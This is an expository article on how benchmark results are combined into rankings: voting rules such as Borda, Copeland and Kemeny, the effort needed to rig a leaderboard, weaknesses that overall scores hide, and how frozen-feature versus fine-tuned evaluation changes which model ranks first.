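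The noise test does show that equal weights on raw scores are not neutral. A task whose scores are widely spread influences the mean more than one whose scores are close together, and noisy answers bring scores closer together. Organisers could correct this by dividing each task's scores by their standard deviation, which would cancel the α exactly. But the standard deviation depends on which models are compared, so adding a model could change the effective weights and reverse the order of two others, as can also happen with mean win rate.

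### Voting rules as a replacement for the mean

*What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) proposes replacing the mean with the Kemeny consensus, the ranking that disagrees least with the rankings from the individual tasks. A ranking's disagreement with a task is the number of pairs of models that the task puts in the opposite order, and the Kemeny consensus is the ranking with the smallest total over all the tasks.

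In the nine-task example, the order 1, 2, 3 has a total of 10, and every other order has at least 12. With model 4 included, the best order is 1, 2, 4, 3, with a total of 15. The Kemeny consensus puts model 1 first with or without model 4, and it resolves the Condorcet cycle by overriding the narrowest result, model 3's five-to-four win over model 1. Arrow's theorem implies that adding a model can change the order of the others in some cases, but adding model 4 doesn't change it here.

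Finding the Kemeny consensus is very slow when there are many models, so Colombo and colleagues approximate it with a Borda count, which gives a model points on each task for every rival it beats. When there are no ties, this produces the same order as mean win rate, so their experiments test a rule that organisers already used. The Borda count also has the same weakness when a new model is added. On the nine tasks, it would move model 2 into first place, just as mean win rate does.

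For suites that report one score per task, replacing the mean with the Borda count changed little at the top. Both rules gave the same winner among 105 systems on GLUE, 24 on SuperGLUE and 15 on XTREME, a multilingual suite. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.92, 0.91 and 0.82, respectively. Positions changed more lower down. On XTREME, the system ranked third by mean score came sixth by Borda count.

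The choice of rule mattered far more on nine datasets for judging generated text, where the metrics have very different scales. Colombo and colleagues compared the mean with two ways of applying the Borda count to individual test items. On eight of the nine datasets, each method produced a different winner.

They also dropped tasks at random and found that the Borda ranking changed less from its full-suite version than the mean ranking did. This is an advantage if tasks are added or removed, though a stable ranking can still be wrong. In another test, they simulated scores on 20 tasks and reversed the order of the systems on some of them. In the settings they report, reversing between two and five tasks was enough to ruin the mean ranking, while the most robust Borda method withstood reversals on about half the tasks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the mean, because in most settings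 the systems' scores were further apart on the reversed tasks than on the others. The test therefore measures sensitivity to scale as well as resistance to bad tasks.

#### Eight rules on the same scores

Rofin and colleagues applied eight voting rules to existing leaderboards. They started with two randomly chosen systems, added the others one at a time, and counted how many additions changed the order of the systems already ranked. This test is closer to ordinary use than a search for the worst possible set of additions. The table shows their results on 30 GLUE systems for the mean and five of the rules, with the number of order changes averaged over 50 runs.

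| Rule | What decides a system's place | Ties | Order changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average score | 1 | 0 |
| Borda | Points for every rival beaten on each task | 0 | 8.0 |
| Dowdall | One point for first place, a half for second, a third for third, and so on | 0 | 9.1 |
| Plurality | Number of first places | 25 | 5.3 |
| Copeland | Rivals it beats on most tasks, minus rivals that beat it on most tasks | 6 | 2.8 |
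| Minimax | Size of its worst defeat by any one rival | 21 | 2.9 |

Majority-based rules are less sensitive to new entrants, but they leave more systems tied. Copeland's rule is the best compromise of the five on these figures. The mean does better than all five on this test, but the test doesn't measure how much the mean depends on scale.

Changing the rule also affected the much-publicised comparison between models and people, whose scores GLUE and SuperGLUE include as a baseline. On the GLUE leaderboard that Rofin and colleagues used, the human baseline ranked 15th by mean score but second by plurality and by Dowdall's rule, because people had the best scores on several tasks. On SuperGLUE, it ranked first under Copeland's rule, plurality and Dowdall's rule. Whether models had overtaken people on these suites therefore depended partly on whether a large lead on some tasks could make up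 for a deficit on others.

None of the rules determines how much each task should count. On SuperGLUE, no system beat all the others in pairwise comparisons when the tasks had equal weight. Rofin and colleagues then looked for weights that would make a given system unbeaten, and found such weights for 10 of the 22 systems. For the language model T5, the weights they report are zero for all but two measures.

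Voting rules can also count one thing many times, so duplicate tasks distort their rankings just as they distort a mean. In another experiment, Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned seven small language models on GLUE and ranked them on performance, efficiency and social bias. Each task had four efficiency measures, including running time and estimated carbon emissions. A plain Borda count favoured models compressed for speed, because more votes came from efficiency than from performance or bias. When the researchers weighted the three groups of measures, DistilBERT, one of the compressed models, came first. When they ranked the models within each group and then combined the three rankings, ALBERT came first.

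### How often does the majority give a consistent order?

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must work for every possible combination of rankings, and real rankings may be more orderly than that. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions under which pairwise majority voting gives a proper ranking. Majority voting already meets the independence condition, so it only has to avoid cycles.

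The best known of their conditions is single-peakedness. Preferences are single-peaked if we can line up the models, for instance from smallest to largest, so that each voter has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it on either side. One voter may prefer the largest model and another the smallest, as long as no voter prefers both ends to the middle. With an odd number of voters, majority voting then can't produce a cycle.

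Gordienko and colleagues treated metrics, rather than tasks, as the voters. They used HELM's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. For each subject, they ranked a set of models separately by accuracy, running time and output length, then checked whether the majority of those three rankings was consistent. It was consistent in 3,825 of 4,731 cases (81%).

However, most of the model sets were very small. Of the 83 sets, 35 contained three models and only five contained more than five. When three voters rank three models at random, the majority order is consistent 94% of the time. The figure is 68% for five models and 14% for nine. Interpolating between these baselines for the actual mix of set sizes gives roughly 80%, so the 3,825 cases are about what chance would produce.

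The wider experiment, which used 42 combinations of metrics, gives better evidence for structure. The majority order was consistent in 94% of them, against 67% for random rankings. Much of this consistency comes from combinations that include several slightly different versions of accuracy. With three accuracy metrics the order was consistent every time, but those metrics already nearly agree, so a voting rule has few disagreements to resolve. Gordienko and colleagues searched the larger set of HELM models and metrics for cycles and found at least one in 51 of the 57 subjects.

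A consistent ranking can also be a bad one. On questions about human ageing, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 answered 85.7% correctly, an earlier version 83.4%, and GPT-3.5 76.2%. The preferences are single-peaked, and majority voting ranks the earlier GPT-4 first, then GPT-3.5, then the later GPT-4. The most accurate model comes last, losing to GPT-3.5 despite a nine-point lead in accuracy, because it took 0.09 seconds longer and its answers were on average about a hundredth of a byte longer. Majority voting ignores the size of each difference, and few users would give up nine points of accuracy for such small gains in speed and brevity.

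Gordienko and colleagues also give a procedure for cases where majority voting produces no consistent ranking. It checks whether one model still beats every other and, if not, reports a shortlist, which is the smallest group of models that all beat every model outside the group. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning problems, ranking seven classifiers by accuracy and two kinds of running time. Half the datasets had a consistent ranking, another 21 had a model that beat all the others, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist. A shortlist is less satisfying than a single winner, but it reflects the votes more accurately when they form a cycle.

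### Which rules are hardest to rig?

Developers have a reason to tune their models to whatever rule a leaderboard uses to combine scores. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* analyzes how many tasks' test data a developer would have to train a given model on to bring it to the top. It covers the MMLU results of 22 models on HELM and the results of 4,507 models on the 24 BBH tasks in the Open LLM Leaderboard. This table gives the number of tasks for the median model.

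| Rule | MMLU, 57 subjects | BBH, 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The calculation for the mean is similar to the one for dropping a task. If the model trails the leader by g points in the mean over k tasks, it needs k × g more points in total to catch up. The easiest way to gain them is to train on the tasks with the most room for improvement until the gains reach that total.

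Mean win rate is harder to rig than mean score because a perfect score on one task can't make up for much elsewhere. Suppose the leader scores 75% on each of 24 tasks and a rival scores 50%. Training on a task raises the rival's score to 100%, which is 25 points above the leader and makes up for one untrained task. The rival can therefore draw level on mean score by training on 12 tasks. Now suppose the leader beats 99% of the field on every task and the rival beats 60%. Training on a task puts the rival only one percentage point ahead in win rate, while each untrained task leaves it 39 points behind, so it would have to train on all 24 to catch up.

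These figures assume that training raises a score to 100% and has no effect on other tasks. Both assumptions help the developer, so real cheating should take more effort under every rule. The median model is also a poor guide to the danger because it is usually too weak to be a plausible winner. Models already near the top are more worrying. On BBH, about 44 models (0.98%) could reach first place under the mean by training on five tasks or fewer, compared with about 22 (0.49%) under mean win rate and 15 (0.33%) under pairwise majority. Mean win rate still does better than the mean among these contenders, but by much less than in the table, and the uncertainty ranges for the two rules overlap.

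The analysis also covers only one method of cheating. Another is to enter extra models, which can change the ranking under mean win rate but has no effect on a mean score. In the nine-task example, the developer of model 2 could break the tie and take first place by publishing model 4, which is worse than model 2 on every task. Organisers who expect many near-identical entries therefore have a reason to avoid mean win rate, even though concern about training on test data is a reason to prefer it.

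### Estimating one capability instead of voting

The Epoch Capabilities Index is not an election. It fits the curve σ(α(C − D)) described earlier, where C is a model's capability and D and α are a benchmark's difficulty and slope. When σ is the logistic curve, we can turn the formula round and read a capability off a single score:

C = D + (1/α) × ln(score / (1 − score))

This method handles missing scores. Suppose model P has taken only an easy benchmark of difficulty 100 and scored 80%, while model Q has taken only a hard one of difficulty 130 and scored 40%. Averaging the available scores would put P far ahead. But if both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, the formula gives P a capability of about 114 and Q about 126. P and Q have no test in common, but the difficulty of the two tests can be compared because other models took both.

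It also helps when benchmarks have different scales. Epoch AI's comparison of ARC-AGI and WeirdML implies slopes of about 0.21 and 0.08, respectively, so an improvement from 45% to 55% is worth about two points of capability on ARC-AGI and five on WeirdML. A plain mean would treat the two improvements as equal.

The fit still gives the benchmarks unequal influence, although nobody sets the weights by hand. Where a benchmark's curve is steep, a small change in C changes the predicted score a lot, so the benchmark constrains the estimate tightly. Where a model scores near 0% or 100%, the curve is almost flat and the benchmark has little effect, which is sensible for a saturated test. But two benchmarks that measure nearly the same ability still count it twice. The method also estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so adding a model can shift the estimates for the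 others and could reverse the order of two models with close values.

The method's main assumption is that one ability accounts for most of the differences between models. If one model has a higher C than another, the method predicts a higher score for it on every benchmark. When two benchmarks rank the models in opposite orders, at least one of the results counts as a prediction error. In the example of P and Q, the method assumes that Q would do very well on the easy test it never took. That is a fair guess if both tests are about mathematics, but a much weaker one if the easy test is about coding or images.

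If the assumption were exactly true and the scores had no noise, every benchmark would give the same order. Any of the voting rules would then reproduce it, and the index would be useful mainly for filling gaps and comparing scales. The index typically correlates strongly with its benchmarks, which suggests the assumption is roughly right for most of them. It is clearly less accurate for the benchmark with the weakest correlation and for the Claude models whose scores departed from the method's predictions. A buyer could see those differences in a score profile, but not in the single value of C.

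## How does one overall score hide a weakness?

A weakness can drop out of an overall score when the organisers combine the results, or earlier, when they choose the tasks.

### Strong tasks offset weak ones

In a suite of twenty equally weighted tasks, each scored out of 100, complete failure on one task lowers the mean by at most 5 points. A model that scores 85 on nineteen tasks and 0 on the last has a mean of 80.75, which ranks it above a model that scores 80 on all twenty.

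Adding tasks makes the ranking more stable, but it also makes this kind of masking easier, because a failure on any one task lowers the overall score less. In a four-task suite, the same failure could lower the score by 25 points, and readers would probably look for the cause.

Unequal weights change how much high scores can offset low ones, but don't prevent it. *Frontier3DBench* (2026) tests 11 frontier models on writing code that builds 3D objects, scenes and interactive open worlds. Objects and scenes each count for 30% of the overall score, and open worlds for 40%. A model that scored 80, 80 and 40 on the three levels would get 64 overall, the same as a model that scored 64 on each. Because open worlds count for more, a model needs about 13 extra points on objects to make up for a ten-point deficit on open worlds. The same offsetting explains how the leader of the Open LLM Leaderboard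 can rank 441st on MATH.

### A category average hides a weak subgroup

Reporting several category scores helps, but each category score is also an average. Ozaki (2026), in *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work*, tested 20 open-weight models on eight tasks from a scientific journal's office. One task combined 8 references to reformat with 10 Japanese-language questions about the journal's rules. If the two parts shared one score, a model that answered every question correctly but got every reference wrong would score 10 out of 18, or 56%. Ozaki reports the two parts separately because they require different abilities.

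Another task was to find 40 rule violations that Ozaki had planted in a manuscript. The best model found 36. A short program that used pattern-matching and arithmetic, but no language model, found 31, including all four that the model missed. A reader who saw only the model's 90% score would not know that a simple program could find the violations it missed.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) provides the most detailed evidence on subgroups. It presents BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks with 839,000 items in 10 languages. A trained classifier labels each item by subject, by the skill it needs (knowledge, reasoning or value judgement) and by whether it concerns a particular culture. There are six broad subjects, divided into 64 narrower ones. The BenchHub team ran 15 open-weight models on about 33,000 English and 21,500 Korean items.

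Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 72.4% in science and Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3-4B scored 73.1%, so the two look about equal. But on the maths items, which count towards the science score, Llama got only 30.8%, against 60.0% for Qwen. Llama was ahead in all nine other science subjects, from astronomy to statistics.

Mathematical ability may not fully explain that gap. Ministral 8B, one of the weakest models in the comparison, scored 47.5% on maths, well above Llama, although Llama beat it in physics by 81.7% to 47.0%. This suggests that Llama lost some maths points because of the answer format. BenchHub marks short answers by matching them against a reference, so a right answer in an unexpected form can count as wrong. A score profile shows which subjects a model did badly in, but you usually have to read its answers to find out why.

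### Equal scores with different profiles

Qwen3-14B and Mistral Small 3.2 have the same overall accuracy, 66.2%, on random samples of BenchHub's English items, but their scores by subject are quite different.

| Subject | Qwen3-14B | Mistral Small 3.2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 79.0 | 71.4 | 7.6 |
| Technology | 66.9 | 66.6 | 0.3 |
| Humanities and social science | 65.4 | 68.2 | 2.8 |
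| Culture | 55.9 | 63.6 | 7.7 |
| Social intelligence | 53.1 | 47.7 | 5.4 |
| Art and sports | 45.8 | 61.1 | 15.3 |

BenchHub calls the average of such differences, ignoring their sign, the profile gap. For these two models it is 6.5 points. Among all pairs of models whose overall accuracies were within 5 points of each other, the median overall gap was 1.24 points, while the median profile gap was 4.70 across subjects, 5.02 across skills and 4.49 across the two cultural labels. The largest profile gap across subjects was 8.46.

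How much of the 4.70 could be chance depends on the size of the categories. If two models each have a true accuracy p on n items, and their errors are independent, luck alone gives them an average difference of about

0.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

The team sampled up to 150 items per fine category and answer format. With n = 150 and p = 0.65, the formula gives 4.4 points, so a median of 4.70 across the fine categories would be almost uninformative.

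Averaging over the six broad subjects reproduces a median of about 4.7 from the published accuracies, which shows that the team used those subjects instead. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* doesn't give the number of items in each subject, but 33,000 items over six subjects is an average of about 5,500, and at that size luck contributes about 0.7 points. Even a subject with 1,000 items would have only 1.7 points of noise. Models also tend to miss the same items, which reduces the noise further. Most of the 4.70 is therefore real, but not all of it is masking, since a model that was 1.24 points better in every subject would have a profile gap of 1.24.

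Scores in the fine categories warrant more caution. Every English score for sculpture is a multiple of one fourteenth, which suggests that the category has 14 items. A single answer would then be worth about seven points, so Mistral Small's perfect score there is weak evidence of its ability.

The models' accuracy ranking also depends on the subject. Science and "art and sports" have little in common, and 31 of the 105 pairs of models (29.5%) swap places between them, a Kendall's tau of about 0.4. Only 13 pairs swap places between science and technology.

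Labelling errors probably don't explain the swaps. In validation, the classifier got the broad subject right 87% of the time. When the team corrupted 30% of the labels at random, the share of swapped pairs fell to 15.6%. Wrong labels mix the subjects together, which makes them look more alike.

#### Changing the mix of subjects

The team also tested how much the overall ranking depends on the mix of subjects. They drew 100 test sets of 1,000 items with each of four methods: random sampling, sampling spread across the subjects, and two that copied the subject mixes of MixEval and Chatbot Arena. Both are popular general-purpose evaluations, but humanities and social science make up more than half of MixEval and only 25.5% of Chatbot Arena.

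Switching recipes moved the average model's accuracy by 3.4 points in English and 5.0 in Korean. The team also compared each model's ranks under every pair of recipes and found a statistically significant difference in 53.3% of the English comparisons. Some of these differences may be very small, because with 100 draws per recipe a test can detect even slight shifts in rank.

By average accuracy, only four of the 105 model pairs swap order between the random mix and the Chatbot Arena mix, including the top two. Qwen3-Next-80B leads Qwen3-30B-A3B by 0.8 points on the random mix and trails it by 1.7 on the Chatbot Arena mix. The overall ranking is therefore fairly stable, even though models with similar overall scores have clearly different profiles.

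Even when test items are chosen for a particular use, the overall score can hide a weakness. For a legal chatbot, the team took an equally weighted average of scores on law questions, reasoning questions, and questions that need a free-form answer. Qwen3-30B-A3B came first overall but fifth on the law questions, with 63.8% against 67.7% for Llama 3 70B. Its lead in reasoning helped make up the difference. A four-point gap in one narrow category may be partly luck, but a firm that read only the combined score wouldn't know to check.

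### A saturated task no longer separates models

Suppose that any strong model can answer 95% of the questions in a maths test, and that the other 5% are hard. Model E solves 80% of the hard questions and model F solves 20%, so their overall scores are 99 and 96. The 60-point gap on the hard questions, the only ones that separate the two models, becomes a 3-point gap on the whole test, which could be due to chance if the test has 100 questions. If the test is one of twenty equally weighted tasks in a suite, this gap changes the difference between the models' mean scores by only 0.15 points.

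The ARC-AGI puzzles are a real example. On the first version, ARC-AGI-1, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5%, according to *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize Foundation, July 2026), and GPT-6 Astra scored 98.5%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). On the third version, ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. The gap between them was one point on the saturated first version but 32.5 points on the third. ARC-AGI-3 is harder, and it also tests abilities that ARC-AGI-1 left out.

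### The suite lacks the task that would show the weakness

A benchmark can include a task that barely affects the overall score. Fewer than 0.3% of MixEval's items call for value judgements, so a model that got every one of them wrong would lose less than 0.3 points. A benchmark's name doesn't reliably reveal such gaps. BenchHub compared the subjects that each English benchmark advertises with the subjects of its items, and found that 65.1% of the items fell outside the advertised subjects.

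In ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test in which the player gets a 64-by-64 grid and a handful of possible actions, but no explanation of the rules or the goal. The player must explore, set goals, plan, and model how the environment works. Earlier versions tested only the last of these four abilities. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists memory as another new demand.

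Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a verified score of 98% on ARC-AGI-1. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the model's preview version scored 0.37%, the best frontier result in the first edition of the ARC-AGI-3 paper. In the April revision, Claude Opus 4.6 is ahead with 0.50%. People could solve all the benchmark's environments.

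The ARC-AGI-1 score is the percentage of puzzles solved, while the ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with people. A model that finished a level after a lot of trial and error would get little credit, so Gemini's 0.37% doesn't mean it solved 0.37% of the environments.

The 98% may also overstate what the model could do. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, an earlier Google model, it presented the puzzles as grids of numbers, without mentioning ARC or saying which colour each number stood for. The model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, as ARC does. The foundation takes this as a strong sign that the training data included a lot of ARC material. The official test puzzles are private, so the model can't simply have memorised them. But *ARC-AGI-3* argues that a developer could generate millions of similar puzzles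 and train on those, whether or not the aim was to do well on the test.

BenchHub simulated a cruder version of the problem by training a small open model, OLMoE, on test questions from MATH. The model then ranked first of five on MATH, with a score of 84%, but fourth on a mix of nine maths benchmarks, with 22%. Gemini's gap between the two ARC versions could likewise come partly from practice on one format, and partly from untested abilities. A reader who saw only the 98% score would not have noticed either cause.

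Later models have closed much of the gap, so the launch result no longer describes the strongest models. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026). It scored 99.9% on another harness, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes as preserving the model's reasoning between steps. The Decoder reported at the launch that anyone could play 25 of the environments, so some of the gain may again come from familiarity with the format.

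### How much does a general ability explain?

Language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which is a good reason to pay attention to overall scores. Researchers measure this tendency with factor analysis, which looks for a few unobserved quantities that would account for the correlations between tests. With a single general factor, and with scores standardised to a variance of 1, the equation is

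score of model i on benchmark k = λₖ × gᵢ + remainder

Here g is the model's general ability and λ is the benchmark's loading, meaning how strongly its scores follow g. A share λ² of the variation in scores on that benchmark is explained by g. *AI Cartography* (2026) contrasts this statistical model with one in which every benchmark measures a separate ability, uncorrelated with the others, an assumption it attributes to many leaderboards.

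Benchmark scores are clearly correlated. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variation, with every loading above 0.76. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that an earlier analysis by Ilić and Gignac (2024) put the share at 65.6%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives 90%, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks. It also gives 0.42 as the minimum correlation but elsewhere mentions a pair at 0.04, so the lower shares from the other two analyses deserve more weight.

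One study of 29 models on HELM found three factors rather than one: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension correlated with the other two at 0.43 and 0.51, so models that were good at comprehension tended to be good at the others, but with many exceptions.

Models can have serious weaknesses even when a single factor, general ability, explains 75% of the variance in their scores. On a typical benchmark, the remaining quarter of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation half that of the scores (√0.25 = 0.5). If models' scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 15 points, a prediction from general ability will typically be off by 7 or 8 points. If these errors are independent and follow a bell curve, about one model in five will score at least 15 points below its prediction on at least one of ten such benchmarks.

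General ability also explains less of the variation in scores when the models are similar, as they usually are when someone is choosing between them. If general ability has half the standard deviation in a shortlist that it has in the whole population, its variance falls to a quarter, from 0.75 to about 0.19. If the remaining variance stays at 0.25, general ability then explains 43% of the variance in scores instead of 75%. Strong correlations across a whole leaderboard are therefore compatible with BenchHub's finding that models with nearly equal totals have different profiles.

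#### What the remaining variation contains

Some of what an overall score misses is factual knowledge. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a single general factor on the Open LLM Leaderboard, but GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which both depend on recalling facts accurately, still correlated after controlling for that factor. A model that did better on one than the general factor predicted tended to do so on the other too.

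Creative ability may also be partly separate from general ability. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six creative domains and found that one factor explained 81.5% of the variation. The factor remained after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy on letter-string analogies, a measure of abstract reasoning. This is moderate evidence for a separate creative ability. However, one kind of reasoning puzzle is a narrow measure of general ability, so the creative factor could still partly reflect it.

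The rest is noise, and the estimate of general ability contains noise too. In the leaderboard analysis, the reliability of the factor scores was 0.789, so about a fifth of their variation was error. Some apparent weaknesses would therefore disappear in a second test.

Factor analysis also can't detect a weakness that every model shares, because it works only on differences between models. ARC-AGI-3 would have added almost nothing to any of these analyses in March 2026, when all the frontier models scored below 1%. The benchmark still exposed their weakness because its designers had also tested people.

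## How does the choice between frozen features and fine-tuning change which model wins?

A pretrained model for images, video, speech or brain signals usually can't do a benchmark task on its own. It is an encoder, a network that turns each input into a list of numbers called features, so it needs a head, a second component trained to turn those features into answers. Testers choose how large the head is and whether to freeze the encoder's weights or fine-tune them too. These choices can change which model ranks first, even when the tasks and the aggregation rule stay the same.

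| Adaptation method | What the testers train | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Nothing: a new example takes the label of the labelled examples with the most similar features | Examples of the same class already lie close together |
| Linear probe | One linear layer | The answer is easy to read out of the features |
| Larger head | A small network on top of the encoder | The features contain the answer, perhaps in a form that takes work to extract |
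| Low-rank fine-tuning | A head, plus small modules added inside the encoder | A limited adjustment of the encoder is enough |
| Full fine-tuning | A head and all the encoder's weights | The pretrained weights are a good starting point for learning the task |

Suppose there are n labelled examples with inputs xᵢ and answers yᵢ. Let f(x; θ) be the features from an encoder with weights θ, θ₀ the pretrained weights, W the weights of a linear head, and L the penalty for a wrong answer. The two objectives are then

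linear probe: choose W to minimise (1/n) Σ L(W f(xᵢ; θ₀), yᵢ)

full fine-tuning: choose W and θ, starting from θ₀, to minimise (1/n) Σ L(W f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Fine-tuning could leave θ at θ₀, so its best possible fit to the training examples is at least as good as the probe's, but it can still do worse on new examples. *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (Ramtoula, Lajoie and colleagues, 2025) compares adaptation methods on VTAB-1k, a version of VTAB with 1,000 labelled images per task. For one encoder, full fine-tuning beat a linear probe on 15 of the 19 tasks. But on a task with 397 kinds of scene, where each kind has only two or three training images, fine-tuning scored 39.6% and the probe scored 56.9%.

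### Masked autoencoders

The best-known reversal dates from 2021, when linear probes were a popular way to compare image encoders. Linear probes suited contrastive methods such as MoCo v3, which train an encoder to give similar features to altered copies of one image and different features to other images. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that instead hides a large part of each image and trains a network to reconstruct the missing pixels.

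*Stare at What You See* (2022) collected results from the original papers on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs. With a linear probe on a medium-sized encoder, MoCo v3 scored 76.7% and the masked autoencoder 68.0%. MoCo v3 also had the higher linear-probe score on a larger encoder, but it fell behind when He and colleagues fine-tuned even part of that encoder. The masked autoencoder led by 2.6 points when the last four blocks of layers were trained. Training a single block raised its accuracy from 73.5% to 81.0%, and training four to six brought it close to the accuracy of full fine-tuning. He and colleagues concluded that linear-probe and fine-tuning results were largely uncorrelated.

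An invented example shows how the ranking can reverse. Encoder G describes each image with two numbers, u and v, each either +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The right answer is "yes" exactly when u and v are equal. No straight line separates the "yes" cases from the "no" cases, so a linear probe gets at most three of the four combinations right, or 75%. Encoder H produces one number whose sign matches the answer 90% of the time, so H wins by 15 points under a linear probe. A head that can multiply u by v gets every answer right from G's features, so G wins by 10 points with that head. He and colleagues interpret their result similarly, saying that the masked autoencoder's features are harder to separate with a linear layer but stronger once a non-linear head can use them.

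The adaptation method also affects how worthwhile longer pretraining seems. MMPretrain, a software library of pretrained vision models, lists results for a large masked autoencoder after 400 and 1,600 passes through the training images. The linear-probe score rises from 70.7% to 75.5%, but the fine-tuned score rises only from 85.2% to 85.7%.

Pretraining on masked images doesn't always lead to a low linear-probe score. BEiT v2, a later encoder trained this way, reached 80.1% in the same collection of results, above MoCo v3. Small gaps in that collection aren't reliable, because the teams pretrained for different lengths of time. The ranking did reverse again with a hybrid of masked and contrastive learning. *Contrastive Masked Autoencoders are Stronger Vision Learners* (2022) reports that the hybrid trailed MoCo v3 on the linear probe but led it by 3.8 points when one block was unfrozen.

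### The size of the head

Speech benchmarks usually keep the encoder frozen and train a simple head, such as a linear layer for classification or a small recurrent network for transcription. In *Speech Self-Supervised Representation Benchmarking* (2023), Zaiem and others found that changing the head severely altered the rankings on every task except speech recognition on the LibriSpeech dataset. A follow-up by Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues, *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking* (2023), argued for larger heads.

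SUPERB, the main benchmark in this field, has two tracks in which entrants choose their own heads, one with a size limit and one without. This prevents a good encoder from scoring badly because of a single unsuitable head. But the score then measures the encoder and head together, and a team that tries fifty heads has an advantage over a team that tries one.

In pathology, rankings can change even between the two simplest methods, nearest neighbours and linear probes. *THUNDER* (2025) compared 23 encoders on microscope images of tissue and found that the gaps between them tended to be smaller with linear probes. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reported that, among 33 models, the encoder Virchow ranked 18th by nearest neighbours and 11th by linear probe. Those seven places may reflect only a small difference in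 performance, because models in the middle of the ranking have similar scores. Extra training that raised Virchow's nearest-neighbour score by 1.5 points moved it up six places.

The term "linear probe" also covers more than one method. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) compares two versions on brain recordings. One averages the features over electrodes and time before the linear layer, and the other passes every feature to a larger linear layer. Across 26 encoders and 22 tasks, keeping all the features raised the mean score from 44.7% to 49.6%. This 4.9-point gain is about four times the best encoder's lead over its strongest outside competitor.

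### Seven video models under four methods

In *VideoGLUE*, Yuan, Gundavarapu and colleagues (2023) adapted seven encoders of the same size to eight datasets about human actions. Four encoders had been trained on still images and three on video. Two of the adaptation methods keep the encoder frozen. One trains a single attention layer on the encoder's final features, and the other trains four attention layers on features from its last four layers. The table shows the average scores, weighting each kind of task equally.

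| Encoder | Learned from | Frozen, one layer | Frozen, four layers | Low-rank | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCa | Images | 31.2 | 36.3 | 49.0 | 55.2 |
| CLIP | Images | 32.8 | 43.3 | 49.3 | 50.9 |
| DINOv2 | Images | 35.0 | 42.5 | 47.0 | 50.5 |
| FLAVA | Images | 31.7 | 39.3 | 44.1 | 49.4 |
| VATT | Video | 39.1 | 46.3 | 49.9 | 52.7 |
| InternVideo | Video | 33.1 | 42.2 | 47.7 | 52.5 |
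| VideoMAE | Video | 32.6 | 40.9 | 45.9 | 51.0 |

CLIP's published average under full fine-tuning is 52.8, but its scores on the individual datasets give 50.9.

CoCa ranks first under full fine-tuning and last with frozen features, whichever head is used. Ten of the 21 encoder pairs change order between the first and last methods in the table, and six of those pairs include CoCa. VATT ranks first or second under every method.

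Much of CoCa's deficit comes from Charades, a dataset of 30-second indoor videos that each show several actions. With frozen features and one attention layer, CoCa scores 8.8 on it and VATT scores 33.3. After full fine-tuning, CoCa scores 55.0 and VATT 55.7. Charades is the only dataset of its kind in the suite, so it makes up a fifth of the frozen average. Without it, CoCa would rise only to sixth, but DINOv2 would fall from second to fifth.

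The full fine-tuning and low-rank averages also leave out the ActivityNet dataset, because its videos are too long to feasibly train the encoder on. That omission doesn't explain CoCa's reversal, since CoCa would still be last with frozen features even without ActivityNet.

Video encoders outscore image encoders on average, by 34.9 to 32.7 with frozen features and one attention layer, and by 52.1 to 51.5 under full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning closes most of the gap, but CoCa is the only image encoder that overtakes the video encoders. Yuan and colleagues conclude that video encoders win with frozen features and image encoders win under full fine-tuning, but the averages support only the claim about frozen features.

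Yuan and colleagues also combine the four methods into one score that gives more weight to methods that need fewer resources. VATT comes first with 43.97 and DINOv2 second with 40.17. The combined score does not show that CoCa is the best choice for anyone who has the resources for full fine-tuning.

### Where in the encoder the answer lies

Ramtoula and colleagues trained a linear probe on each layer of several image encoders for each of the 19 VTAB tasks. Three had learned mostly about what images show: CLIP from captions, DINOv2 by matching altered copies of an image, and a third from ImageNet-21K category labels. These three generally beat a masked autoencoder and SAM, a model for outlining objects, on six of the seven natural-image tasks. The three encoders' best features usually came from the last layer or the one before it.

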